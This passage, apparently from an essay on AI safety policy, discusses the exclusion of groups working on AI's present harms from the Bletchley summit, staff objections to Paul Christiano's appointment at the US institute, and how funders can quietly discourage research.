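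The best-documented exclusion is of groups that work on AI's present harms. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed an open letter complaining that it had marginalised the people AI affected most. Few such groups attended the summit, which commissioned the review that Bengio leads. Organisers have to limit any guest list, so this doesn't prove that they wanted to silence anyone. But it meant that fewer people who studied discrimination or working conditions were present when governments decided what shared evidence they needed.

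Some officials worried about bias in the other direction. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that employees of the agency housing the American institute had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Its anonymous sources feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway, and no evidence has emerged that he distorted the institute's tests.

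A funder can quietly discourage research by declining to renew a grant, though nothing in this conflict compares to a subpoena or a dismissal. The researcher may then move to another subject, and the public never learns what the study would have found. Funders could make this easier to check by publishing rejected proposals, if the applicants agree. Outsiders could then see whether sceptical proposals fail more often than alarming ones of similar quality.
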